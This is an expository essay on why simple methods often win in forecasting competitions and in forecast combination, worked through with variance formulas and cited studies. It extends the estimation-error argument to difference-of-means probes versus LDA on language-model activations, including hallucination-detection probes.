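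Makridakis and Hibon said that M3 confirmed their earlier findings, although neither of the top two methods looked simple at the time. Theta's inventors had described it in a complicated way, but in 2003 Hyndman and Billah showed that it amounts to exponential smoothing plus a trend half as steep as the straight line that best fits the series. If the smoothed level is 200 and the line rises by 4 a month, the forecast for three months ahead is 200 + 3 × 2 = 206. Halving the trend, like Lewandowski's method, avoids extending past growth too far. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) lists such damping first among its principles for economic forecasting.

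Hyndman later ran his own software on the M3 data. Exponential smoothing had an average error of 13.07 and ARIMA 13.57, but the plain average of their forecasts had an error of 12.77, almost the same as the 12.76 he recalculated for Theta. The hidden values were already public by then, so his results are weaker evidence than a competition entry.

Neural networks did poorly on these data. M3 had only one neural network entry. In 2006 Sven Crone organised a follow-up competition on 111 of the monthly series to encourage more, but none of the 60 or so algorithms beat the original M3 entrants. Hyndman's explanation is that the series were too short, since 126 values are too few to fit a good neural network. This assumes that forecasters fit a separate network to each series, as they usually did at the time.

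### M4: a hybrid wins

M4, held in 2018, had 100,000 series. About 95% were yearly, quarterly or monthly, and the rest were weekly, daily or hourly. M4's organisers expected simple methods to come close to the best ones again.

They scored each method relative to a naive forecast like McLaughlin's, because some series are hard for every method and a raw error doesn't show how much of it was avoidable. They used two measures of error. One divides each error by the average of the forecast and the true value, which gives a percentage. The other divides it by the typical change in the series before the cut-off. For each measure, they averaged over all the series and divided the method's result by the naive forecast's, and then took the mean of the two ratios. Suppose a method has an average percentage error of 12, compared with 15 for the naive forecast, and an average scaled error of 1.5, compared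 with 2.0. Its score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{12}{15} + \frac{1.5}{2.0}\right) = \frac{0.80 + 0.75}{2} = 0.775$$

A score of 1 means that the method is no better than the naive forecast. This method's errors are 22.5% smaller.

The percentage measure favours forecasts that are too high, a flaw that Castle and colleagues discuss. If the true value is 100, a forecast of 110 has an error of 10/105, or 9.5%, while a forecast of 90 has an error of 10/95, or 10.5%.

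Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *The M4 Competition*, reported that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, had a percentage error close to 10% lower than that of the organisers' combination benchmark, a plain average of three exponential smoothing methods. The runner-up combined seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, using weights learned by another machine-learning algorithm. But all six pure machine-learning entries did worse than the combination benchmark, and only one beat the naive forecast.

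In M4, sophisticated methods took the top two places by a useful margin, but most of the machine-learning entries would have done better by repeating the last value. The exact order below the top is uncertain. Castle and colleagues moved the cut-off date year by year through the annual series and found that the rankings of simple methods could switch. The results varied about as much in M4, with 23,000 annual series, as in M3, with 645. Adding more series of the same kind doesn't average out a shock that affects most of them in the same year.

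### M5: machine learning wins

M5, held in 2020, used data from a single American retailer, Walmart. Entrants forecast daily sales for the next 28 days in 42,840 series. Of these, 30,490 each tracked one product in one store, and the rest were various totals. Entrants also received data on prices, holidays and special events.

An undergraduate won with LightGBM, a program for building boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the day is a holiday, and predicts one value for each group. Boosting adds many such trees, fitting each new one to the errors of the earlier ones. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, call this the first clear win for machine learning in the M-competitions. The win came five years after Armstrong and a co-author claimed that "complexity harms accuracy"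 whatever the forecasting method.

Winning with machine learning was still hard. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, reported that fewer than one team in ten beat the best benchmark, which used exponential smoothing to forecast each product in each store and added up those forecasts to get the totals. One expert whom Alroomi and colleagues interviewed thought the top few entries were so close that luck had decided their order.

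### Why the result changed

| Competition | Series | Values per series | Outside information | Most accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1982) | 1,001 | 9 to 132 | None | Depended on the measure |
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | 14 to 126 | None | Theta |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | 13 to 9,919 | None | Exponential smoothing with a neural network |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840 | Up to 1,941 | Prices, holidays, events | LightGBM |

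The biggest change was that forecasters went from fitting a separate model to each series, as they did in the early competitions, to learning from many series together. The top two entrants in M4 did this, and by M5 the practice, called cross-learning, was common. Three years of sales data for one toy include only three Decembers. If a shop has the same data for 1,000 toys, it has 3,000 examples of how December affects toy sales, and a single model can learn from all of them.

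Cross-learning greatly increases the data available for each parameter. Armstrong cites a result by Ledolter and Abraham that each unnecessary parameter raises the mean squared forecast error by a fraction $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of past values. With 50 values, ten unnecessary parameters raise it by about 20%. The M5 products have up to 59 million daily values in total, so even 10,000 unnecessary parameters would add less than 0.02%. This estimate is rough, because sales of similar products rise and fall together and so provide less information than independent values would. But it shows why a flexible model can work well for thousands of series at once even if it would be a bad choice for one short series.

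Outside information also gives flexible models an advantage. Boosted trees can use data on price cuts and public holidays, which basic exponential smoothing cannot include, and can learn that a holiday affects some products more than others.

Results from Kaggle, a data science contest website, had already suggested this. In *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard (2021) reviewed six contests from 2014 to 2018 with daily or weekly business data, and used them to make nine predictions about M5. All six winners used cross-learning and combined several models. Statistical methods won the two earliest contests, while boosted trees, neural networks or a mixture of the two won the other four.

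Simple methods came close in some of these contests. In the earliest, on Walmart's weekly sales, the third-placed entrant lined up the holidays and took a weighted average of the two nearest weeks of the previous year, adjusted for growth and warm days. These forecasts were only 4% less accurate than the winner's. The gap was much larger in a later contest on the sales of Rossmann, a chain of drugstores, where the winner's boosted trees beat the best entry built around traditional models by 11% and a simple median of comparable past days by 31%. Because the trees can't extend a trend beyond the values in their training data, the winner corrected for the trend with an older method, linear regression.

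Outside information about promotions, holidays and restaurant reservations, which a business knows in advance, improved the forecasts in most of the contests that supplied it. Weather and economic statistics added little, even though entrants had the actual figures rather than forecasts of them. Weather barely helped even in a contest about how storms affect Walmart's sales.

Bojer and Meldgaard conclude that machine learning does better on detailed series with many zeros, such as the daily sales of one product in one shop, when useful outside information is available. M5 fitted this description, and machine learning won it. But their six contests can't fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of time. XGBoost, the first successful program for boosted trees, came out after the earliest contest, and they accept that newer methods might win the first two contests if they were rerun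 today.

Simple methods are hard to beat when each series is short and the forecaster has no other information. A well-built complex method can do much better when there are many related series and useful outside information, although an off-the-shelf one may not. The competitions therefore don't support a general rule in favour of simple methods.

The steering network that Jin and colleagues trained across many concepts fits this pattern, since on the smaller Gemma model it beat prompting only after training on enough concepts. SAEs also learn from a lot of shared data, but they learn to reconstruct activations, whereas the M5 entrants trained their models to forecast, which is what the organisers scored them on.

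### Which series should count?

Business forecasters complained that M4 had too few weekly and daily series and left out information that companies normally have, such as which products belong together. Bojer and Meldgaard compared the data statistically and found that the M3 and M4 series mostly had stronger trends and were easier to forecast than series from Kaggle competitions. M4 also excluded series with gaps or runs of zeros, which are common in retail.

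M5 corrected these faults but covered only one retailer. Alroomi and colleagues asked forecasting experts why machine learning had won, and they most often credited the dataset. Only 17 of the 73 people invited replied, and most of them expected the success to continue. Fildes, who had defended the first competition against Newbold, now advises forecasters to take proven methods from competitions and then test them on their own data, or on the M4 series that most resemble it.

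M6 moved to financial markets and ran live from 2022 to 2023. Every month, entrants estimated how likely each of 100 stocks and funds was to finish in each fifth of the ranking by return. The benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance for each fifth, which requires no data or model. Most teams did worse, even though they could use any information they found. Past returns contain very little information about future ones, so a model fitted to them can easily learn noise.

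## Why does a plain average of forecasts often beat estimated optimal weights?

Combinations of forecasts did well throughout the M-competitions, but combining forecasts requires deciding how much weight to give each one. John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969) and applied them to two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. Elliott (2011) points out in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict* that even then they noticed a plain average was hard to beat. Later studies kept finding the same thing. Stock and Watson named it the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022).

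The plain average's success is puzzling because the formula for optimal weights can give equal weights, so it should give different weights only when they are better.

### The optimal weight for two forecasts

Suppose two forecasts of the same quantity are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The errors have variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ and covariance $c$. If the first forecast gets weight $w$ and the second gets $1-w$, the error of the combination has the variance

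$$V(w) = w^2 v_1 + (1-w)^2 v_2 + 2w(1-w)\,c$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\,(v_1 + v_2 - 2c) = v_2 - c$, so the best weight is

$$w^* = \frac{v_2 - c}{v_1 + v_2 - 2c}$$

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. Call it $D$.

For example, let $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = 1.2$, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors. The covariance is then 0.548 and $D$ is 1.105, so the optimal weight on the first forecast is 0.652 / 1.105, or about 0.59. The optimal combination has an error variance of 0.815, compared with 0.824 for the plain average. Averaging therefore removes about 18% of the better forecast's error variance, and using the optimal weights removes only another 1%.

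With more than two forecasts, the optimal weights are proportional to the row sums of the inverse covariance matrix of the forecast errors. Estimating these weights therefore requires inverting an estimated covariance matrix, as LDA does.

### What a wrong weight costs

Because $V(w)$ is a quadratic with leading coefficient $D$, it can be rewritten as

$$V(w) = V(w^*) + D\,(w - w^*)^2$$

A wrong weight raises the combined forecast's mean squared error by $D$ times the square of the weight's error. In this example, the plain average's weight is always off by 0.09, which adds 1.105 × 0.09², or about 0.009. An estimated weight is right on average but varies from sample to sample, and the expected increase is $D$ times its squared standard error. Once the standard error exceeds about 0.09, the plain average is the better choice, even though its weight is known to be wrong.

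To estimate the weight by least squares, one regresses $y - f_2$ on $f_1 - f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the forecasts and $y$ is the outcome. With $n$ past observations, the squared standard error of the weight is about $V(w^*)/(nD)$, so estimation raises the expected error variance by about $V(w^*)/n$, a fraction $1/n$ of its minimum. The available gain over the plain average is about 1.1%, so the estimated weight needs about 90 observations to match the plain average, which is more than 22 years of quarterly data. With only 20 observations, the standard error is 0.19 and the expected error variance is almost 4% higher than the plain average's.

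Smith and Wallis (2009) gave this explanation in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* and supported it with simulations and a second look at one of Stock and Watson's studies. They concluded that the plain average's lead in that study was too small to matter in practice.

They also supported the common advice to ignore the covariance when estimating the weight. In the example, this gives a weight of 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.545, and keeps three quarters of the gain. If the errors are normally distributed, this weight also has only half the standard error of the least-squares weight, and it breaks even with the plain average after about 30 observations instead of 90. With the amount of data forecasters usually have, this slightly wrong formula can therefore beat the correct one.

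Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, argue that the theory should treat the weight as random from the start. When they do this for two forecasts with normal errors, the variance of the combination increases by

$$\text{var}(w)\,\text{var}(f_1 - f_2) + \text{cov}(w,\, f_1 - f_2)^2$$

The left-hand term is the added error derived above, since $\text{var}(f_1 - f_2)$ is $D$, but the covariance is new. If the estimated weight on the first forecast tends to be higher when that forecast exceeds the other, the combination will be too high on average, even though both forecasts are unbiased. This could easily happen when the same data produce the forecasts and the weights.

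The bias is probably the smaller problem. With 20 observations and a correlation of 0.1 between the weight and the gap, the bias would be about 0.02. The bias and the extra variance would together add 0.0008 to the mean squared error, compared with 0.041 from the ordinary noise in the weight. Claeskens and colleagues also point out that adding a constant to the combination absorbs the bias. Their account is more general than Smith and Wallis's, but in this example nearly all the added error comes from the source Smith and Wallis describe, the ordinary noise in the weight.

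### How large are the available gains?

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the gains from optimal weights are usually small. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, tested this with forecasts of American economic growth from the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. They formed all 6,648 possible groups of three forecasters who had answered in more than 40 of the same quarters. The estimated weights always beat the plain average on the data used to fit them, as least squares guarantees. On new data, the plain average did better in about half of the groups. Many groups share members, so the evidence is weaker than the number of groups suggests, but estimating the weights clearly brought no reliable benefit.

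The forecasters in the survey had similar error variances, and every pair had positively correlated errors. Elliott and Liao therefore generated random covariance matrices with equal variances and no negative correlations, and calculated how much the optimal weights would gain if they were known. Most gains were below 5%. Estimating weights for $m$ forecasts from $T$ observations raises the error variance by a fraction of about $(m-1)/T$. For seven forecasts and 100 observations, this increase is 6%, which is larger than nearly all of the gains. With 200 observations it is 3%, which is larger than about 90% of them.

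These results also depend on the assumption that no optimal weight is negative. A forecast's optimal weight can be negative when the forecast resembles a noisier copy of another, because subtracting some of it cancels part of their shared error. In the two-forecast example, this happens when the correlation exceeds 0.91. Elliott and Liao drew the correlations at random and fitted the weights to 100 observations. The plain average beat least-squares weights in every setting under this assumption, but lost in every setting without it. With four forecasts and no such assumption, the mean squared error was 1.520 for least-squares weights and 1.578 for the average.

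Elliott and Liao based their assumptions about variances and correlations on the survey data, but added the one about negative weights separately. That assumption has some indirect support, because in the random draws that included it, the average won 50% to 54% of the time, about as often as in the survey.

### Outcomes that nobody can predict

Elliott found another reason for small gains, which applies even when the optimal weights are far from equal. Much of forecasters' error comes from shocks that none of them could have foreseen, such as a sudden jump in the price of oil. A shared shock with variance $s$ adds $s$ to $v_1$, $v_2$ and $c$. These additions cancel in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for $w^*$, so the optimal weight stays the same.

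The absolute gain from optimal weighting also stays the same, but estimating the weight adds more error because it has to be learned from noisier outcomes. In the two-forecast example, a shared shock of variance 1 raises the best possible error variance from 0.815 to 1.815. The gain is still 0.009, and the estimated weight now needs about 200 observations to match the plain average.

Elliott simulated three forecasts with optimal weights of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. When the shared shock had a standard deviation of 1, the plain average had 26% more error than the estimated weights. At a standard deviation of 4, the two were about equal, and at 7 the plain average was 2.5% better. The estimated weight on the best forecast still averaged about 0.75. A researcher could therefore find very unequal weights, even statistically significant ones, and gain nothing by using them. Since shocks accumulate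 over time, estimated weights should be more useful for forecasting next quarter than next year.

### Weights that go out of date

So far, we have treated the optimal weight as constant. Timmermann (2006) reviews the theory in *Forecast Combinations*. In an earlier version, he calls the reasons for the success of simple combinations "poorly understood". Besides estimation error, he discusses faulty models and relationships that change over time.

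If the two forecasters in the example swap places, so that the first becomes the less accurate one, the optimal weight on the first forecast falls from 0.59 to 0.41. The old weight of 0.59 is now off by 0.18, twice as far as the plain average, so it adds four times as much expected squared error as the average does. The average adds the same amount of error before and after the swap.

When a series' dynamics change over time, fitting the weights only to recent data keeps them more up to date but increases estimation error. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, simulated series whose dynamics changed every 50 periods. Least-squares weights fitted to the whole history had 1.03 times the error of the plain average. Fitting them to only the last 20 observations raised this ratio to about 1.6, although that figure varied a lot between simulations. For weights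 that ignored the covariances, the shorter history lowered the ratio from 1.005 to 0.98.

Instability is therefore hard to separate from estimation error, because it limits how much past data is useful. If the optimal weights were stable, a forecaster could wait for the 90 observations. But there is little evidence that optimal weights change over time. Elliott notes that few studies report tests rejecting stable weights.

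### Is estimation error the whole story?

Qian and colleagues accept that estimation error matters but think that researchers often choose the wrong kind of method. Sometimes one forecast is already about as good as any combination could be, and the aim should be to find it. At other times the forecasts contain different information, and a combination can beat them all. With $K$ candidates and $T$ periods of data, trying to match the best single forecast adds forecast error on the order of $\log(K)/T$, while trying to match the best combination adds error on the order of $K\log(1+T/K)/T$ when $T$ is large. For ten candidates and 400 periods, the second expression is about 16 times the first. These rates omit constants, but they show how much error the search for the best combination can add when there is little to gain from one.

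The plain average can also be badly wrong. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two unrelated influences plus noise, and each forecaster sees only one of them. If the influences are 3 and 2, the forecasts are 3 and 2 and the average is 2.5, but the best prediction is their sum, 5, so each forecast should get a weight of 1. Bates and Granger's formula can't produce these weights because it requires the weights to sum to 1, and under that restriction equal weights are optimal. In simulations of this case, Qian and colleagues found that unrestricted least-squares weights beat the average when the outcome was fairly predictable but did worse when noise dominated.

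Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, describes a milder version, due to Granger, in which forecasters share some public information and each also has some private information. Suppose the public information points to growth of 2%, and two forecasters each have separate private news that adds one percentage point. Both forecast 3%, so their average is 3%, but all the information together points to 4%. The average counts the public information in full but each piece of private news only by half. Christopher Crowe used a related idea to adjust average growth forecasts for 38 countries, keeping the forecasters' weights equal and correcting the average itself. According to Wallis, the adjustment could have reduced the typical error by about 5% in 2007 and 2008.

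Qian and colleagues also suspect that the published evidence makes the average look better than it is. Researchers usually discard poor forecasts before combining the rest, and professional forecasters discard their own poor models. In one simulation, Qian and colleagues ranked candidate models and combined only the best ones. When they kept the top 80%, a method called AFTER, which gives more weight to candidates with good past records, had about 5% less error than the average. When they kept the top 10%, the two methods were practically equal. Choosing what goes into the average is also a form of estimation, but the comparison doesn't count the error this adds. Qian and colleagues also suggest that researchers are less likely to report a mediocre result for the average, although they offer no data.

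Their own proposal treats the plain average as a candidate alongside AFTER and least squares, then uses AFTER to combine the three. They tested it on the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 1990, with 13 or 14 forecasters per variable and two ways of filling in missing answers. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the plain average, as a range across the two ways of filling in answers.

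| Variable | Least squares | Ignoring covariances | AFTER | Combined proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price level (GDP deflator) | 1.88–2.17 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Output growth | 1.64–1.83 | 1.00 | 1.11–1.13 | 1.01–1.03 |
| Unemployment | 1.69–1.79 | 0.99 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.98 |

The poor results for least squares are consistent with estimation error. The first estimates used a quarter of the data, or about 22 observations for as many as 14 weights. Ignoring the covariances was enough to avoid the problem and never did worse than the plain average. The combined proposal also avoided large losses, but it clearly beat the plain average only for the price level.

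Qian and colleagues conclude that the sophisticated methods failed because they were "not sophisticated enough". Their results do show that an elaborate method can avoid some of the error that comes from estimating weights. But their method does this partly by falling back on the plain average when the other methods do badly, so it hardly contradicts the estimation-error explanation.

### Tests that miss real differences

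In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) attribute the puzzle to the usual tests and the usual way of estimating weights. In their simulations, they fitted weights on half of each sample and used the other half to test whether the fitted weights beat equal ones. When the best weight was 0.25 rather than the equal weight of 0.5, the test detected the difference less than half the time in samples of fewer than 1,000 observations.

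Small differences between weights are hard to detect because they barely change the expected loss. If two weights differ by $\delta$, their expected losses differ by an amount proportional to $\delta^2$, but the noise in an average of $T$ losses shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The test therefore needs $\delta$ to be larger than roughly $T^{-1/4}$, so detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times as many observations. If the simulation scaled this way, detecting a difference of 0.09, as in the two-forecast example, would take more than 50,000 observations.

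Tests that rarely detect differences explain why so many studies find no significant improvement over the average. They can't explain why the average often has the lower error, let alone why least squares had 64% to 117% more error in the survey, because failing to detect a difference doesn't make the worse method look better.

Frazier and colleagues trace the problem to the usual two-step method, in which forecasters fit each model separately and then choose the weights. If they fit the models and weights together, each model can capture what the others miss. Frazier and colleagues show that, except in trivial cases, this one-step method beats equal weights when there are enough data. For daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the puzzle appeared with some models under the two-step method but not under the one-step method.

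However, stock markets supply thousands of daily observations, and fitting the models and the weights together means estimating more parameters at once. It also requires access to the models, while someone who combines survey answers has only the forecasts. The puzzle is well documented for survey data.

### When estimated weights win

The condition for two forecasts carries over to many. With $m$ forecasts and $T$ past observations, estimated weights beat the plain average when the proportional gain exceeds roughly $(m-1)/T$ and the past is a good guide to the future. This is more likely when the record is long and stable, there are few forecasts, outcomes are fairly predictable, and the forecasts are very unequal.

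Estimated weights can also beat the plain average when many forecasts are near-copies of each other. Elliott and Liao simulated eight forecasters with equal error variances, two with unrelated errors and six who nearly always agreed. The plain average gives three quarters of the weight to those six, although together they provide little more information than one. With 100 observations, the plain average had a mean squared error of 1.735, least-squares weights had 1.614, and the best possible was 1.5. Averaging only the subset of forecasters with the best past record, which is simpler than least squares, reached 1.530. Other simulations used randomly drawn correlations and had no negative optimal weights, which left little room to improve on the plain average. There, the subset method was somewhat worse than the plain average but usually better than least squares.

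In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1983), Winkler and Makridakis tried five ways of estimating weights, and two beat the unweighted average. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues compared many schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. Few beat the average for economic growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. Qian and colleagues note that this improvement became doubtful once the data included the financial crisis, as one would expect if the best weights change over time. The runner-up in the M4 forecasting competition avoided the shortage of data by learning its weights from many series at once.

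### Shrinking the weights towards equality

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the estimated weight $\hat{w}$ and one half. Shrinkage uses a point in between,

$$w_k = \tfrac{1}{2} + k\,(\hat{w} - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where $k = 0$ gives the plain average and $k = 1$ gives the estimated weight. Its expected cost relative to the best weight is

$$D\left[(1-k)^2\,(w^* - \tfrac{1}{2})^2 + k^2\,\text{var}(\hat{w})\right]$$

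The left-hand term in the brackets is squared bias, the price of pulling the weight away from its best value. The other is variance, the price of trusting a noisy estimate. Their sum is smallest at

$$k = \frac{(w^* - \frac{1}{2})^2}{(w^* - \frac{1}{2})^2 + \text{var}(\hat{w})}$$

In the two-forecast example, $k = n/(n+90)$, where 90 is the break-even number of observations. With 20 observations, $k$ is 0.18, so an estimated weight of 0.78 shrinks to 0.55. At the break-even point, $k$ is one half, and the shrunk weight adds half as much error, compared with the optimal weight, as either the plain average or the estimated weight.

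The table gives the expected error variance for each method in the example, assuming normal errors and stable relationships. The best possible value is 0.815.

| Past observations | Plain average | Least squares | Ignoring the covariance | Least squares, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.827 | 0.822 |
| 90 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| 400 | 0.824 | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.816 |

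With the right $k$, shrinkage always does at least as well as both the average and least squares. But calculating that $k$ requires knowing $w^*$, and if we knew $w^*$, we could use it directly instead of shrinking. In practice, we have to estimate $k$ from the data or choose it by a rule of thumb, so it can be wrong too.

*Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* derives the best $k$ and tests it on the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The shrunk weights beat both equal and optimal weights when the forecast errors met the assumptions behind the derivation. The raw survey errors probably don't meet those assumptions, and the paper gives standardising the past data as one fix.

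Shrinking too much gives up most of the possible gain. In the simulation with six near-copies, Elliott and Liao also tried an existing shrinkage method, which scored 1.702. That was not much better than the plain average's 1.735 and considerably worse than the 1.614 from least squares without shrinkage.

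## Does estimation error explain why simple probes do so well?

Weighting forecasts and separating two classes of activations are nearly the same calculation. The optimal weights for a set of unbiased forecasts are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the class means. Without $\Sigma^{-1}$, the first formula gives the plain average and the second gives the difference of means. The plain average often beats estimated optimal weights because forecasters can't estimate $\Sigma$ well enough, and the difference of means might beat LDA for the same reason.

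Probes need a far larger matrix than forecasts do. *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (Shen and Dong, 2025) restates the classical result that no classifier makes fewer errors than LDA if the classes are Gaussian clouds of the same known shape. The smaller Gemma model in AxBench has 2,304 coordinates per activation, so the covariance matrix describing that shape has 2,304 × 2,305 / 2 = 2,655,360 distinct numbers. AxBench supplies 144 examples per concept to estimate them from. The difference of means doesn't require estimating any of them.

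Researchers can get more examples by treating every token as one, but tokens from the same text share a subject, a style and a label, so they aren't independent. By a formula from survey sampling, $m$ tokens from one text whose activations have a correlation of $\rho$ carry roughly as much information as $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With 100 tokens per text and a correlation of 0.1, the 14,400 tokens in 144 texts are equivalent to about 1,320 independent examples, which is still fewer than the number of coordinates.

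### What the covariance matrix can add

Suppose activations have two coordinates that vary independently within each class, with variances of 4 and 1, and the class averages differ by 1 in each coordinate. The difference of means is (1, 1), so it scores an activation by adding the two coordinates. The classes' average scores differ by 2, and the scores within a class have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. For Gaussian classes,

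$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap between average scores}}{\sqrt{2} \times \text{standard deviation within a class}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives the difference of means an AUROC of about 0.74.

LDA divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance, which gives the direction (0.25, 1). Its scores have a gap of 1.25 and a variance of 0.25² × 4 + 1 = 1.25, so its AUROC is about 0.79. The separation, defined as the gap divided by the standard deviation, is 1.12 for LDA and 0.89 for the difference of means, or 80% of LDA's.

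LDA has this advantage only if the variances are known. Suppose the averages are known but the covariance matrix has to be estimated from $n$ independent examples with $d$ coordinates. For Gaussian data, LDA keeps about $\sqrt{1 - d/n}$ of the ideal separation. It matches a difference of means that keeps 80% only if $d/n$ is at most 0.36. With 2,304 coordinates, that takes at least 6,400 examples, about 44 times as many as AxBench provides. This threshold corresponds to the 90 observations that the estimated forecast weight needed to break even.

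### When coordinates outnumber examples

With fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. LDA then usually uses the pseudo-inverse, which ignores every direction in which the sample doesn't vary. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, studied this version of LDA on pairs of Gaussian classes that are at least a certain distance apart and whose variances stay within fixed bounds. They proved that its worst-case error rate over all such pairs tends to one half, the same as guessing, as the ratio of coordinates to examples goes to infinity.

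Their proof treats the case where all coordinates are independent and have equal variance. The sample then spans a random subspace of about $n$ of the $d$ dimensions, and the pseudo-inverse discards the part of the mean difference outside it. The remaining part has about $\sqrt{n/d}$ of the original length, which is a quarter for 144 examples and 2,304 coordinates.

The simple method that they recommend is not quite the difference of means. It divides each coordinate by its own variance but ignores the correlations between coordinates. Statisticians call this naive Bayes. In the example above it coincides with LDA, because the two coordinates are uncorrelated. Its worst-case error stays below one half if the examples greatly outnumber the logarithm of the number of coordinates and the correlations aren't too strong. Bickel and Levina measure their strength by $K$, the ratio of the largest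 to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and show that naive Bayes keeps at least

$$\frac{2\sqrt{K}}{1+K}$$

of the ideal separation. The same inequality covers the difference of means if $K$ comes from the covariance matrix instead. The example above has $K = 4$, for which the limit is exactly 0.8, so it is the worst possible case for that ratio.

Activations probably have a much larger ratio. Bickel and Levina point out that if every pair of coordinates has the same positive correlation, $K$ grows without limit as coordinates are added, and naive Bayes does no better than guessing in the worst case either. Activations have a similar problem, since Delisle and Tan found that a single direction can hold most of the variance. At $K = 100$, the inequality guarantees only 20% of the separation. The theorem therefore explains why plain LDA fails with 144 examples, but it doesn't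 guarantee that a difference of means will work. That method has its own estimation error, because it estimates two means, each with 2,304 coordinates, from the same 144 texts.

In practice, most people use LDA with shrinkage, which replaces the estimated covariance matrix $\hat{\Sigma}$ with $(1-\gamma)\hat{\Sigma} + \gamma I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary LDA, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is the difference of means. The penalty in logistic regression works similarly. If the classes are balanced and the penalty is very strong, the fitted direction approaches the difference of means. Choosing the penalty therefore also means choosing how far to trust the covariance estimated from the data. Shen and Dong instead restrict the inverse matrix to 20 learned directions. For 2,304 coordinates, this reduces the number of values to estimate from 2.66 million to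 46,080. In 20 simulations, most with 200 training examples, their method beat the classifiers they compared it with, including shrinkage LDA and a neural network, 17 times. As with forecast weights, an elaborate method can do well if it is designed to limit estimation error.

### Hallucinated answers

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, looked for estimation error in real activations. They trained probes to separate factual answers from hallucinated ones, which contain false or unsupported content. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three public datasets. The answers came from the datasets, not from the models under study. The table shows the average AUROC over the nine model-dataset pairs.

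| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Any linear probe, after removing the difference of means | 0.499 |
| Difference of means only | 0.834 |
| Difference of means plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |

The collapse to 0.499, which Lee and colleagues read as proof that the difference of means is necessary for detection, would happen with almost any data. Once both classes have the same average, LDA's formula gives a vector of zeros, and so does logistic regression on balanced classes. The other directions can still help detection. In the two-coordinate example, the direction (1, −1) has an AUROC of 0.5 on its own because the classes have the same average along it, but LDA uses it to cancel some of the noise in the sum of the coordinates, which raises the AUROC from 0.74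 to 0.79.

In the other rows, the difference of means falls 0.118 short of the best probe, and LDA with shrinkage closes 73% of that gap, so most of the shortfall comes from ignoring the covariance. In another experiment, they corrected fully for the estimated covariance by whitening the activations (rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance) before fitting the penalised logistic regression. With a strong penalty, this roughly amounts to LDA without shrinkage. The AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790, below the 0.834 of the bare difference of means. We would expect this pattern from estimation error, with the full correction worse than none and a partial correction better than either. On TruthfulQA, each training set had about 3,300 examples, fewer than the number of coordinates, which was at least 3,584.

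The amount of data mattered too. A probe restricted to three directions beat logistic regression fitted to all coordinates when there were 200 labels or fewer, but lost to it when there were 500 or more.

Lee and colleagues also argue that elaborate probes fail because they fit noise in the covariance. A small neural network came within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine combinations, which is good evidence that the boundary between the classes was close to flat. Their comparison with more complicated designs is weaker. Of the 12 alternatives they built, the 11 that apply within a single dataset scored between 0.680 and 0.890, but several of these keep only summaries of the raw activations, so they may have lost information instead of fitting noise. Published methods also scored below their original results, partly because some were designed for text that the model is generating.

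Their own direction, the difference of means from the dataset answers, didn't work in a small trial on 817 answers that a version of Qwen had generated. Its AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. Directions from different datasets were also nearly perpendicular, while directions from two halves of TruthfulQA were very similar. A simple probe is enough to detect hallucinations of the kind it was trained on, but these results don't support a single, general direction for hallucination.

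### Doctors' shorthand

A covariance matrix can also go out of date, as forecast weights can. Suppose the two coordinates in the example swap variances in new data, from 4 and 1 to 1 and 4. The difference of means still has an AUROC of 0.74, but LDA falls from 0.79 to 0.67 because it still puts most of its weight on the second coordinate, which now has the larger variance.

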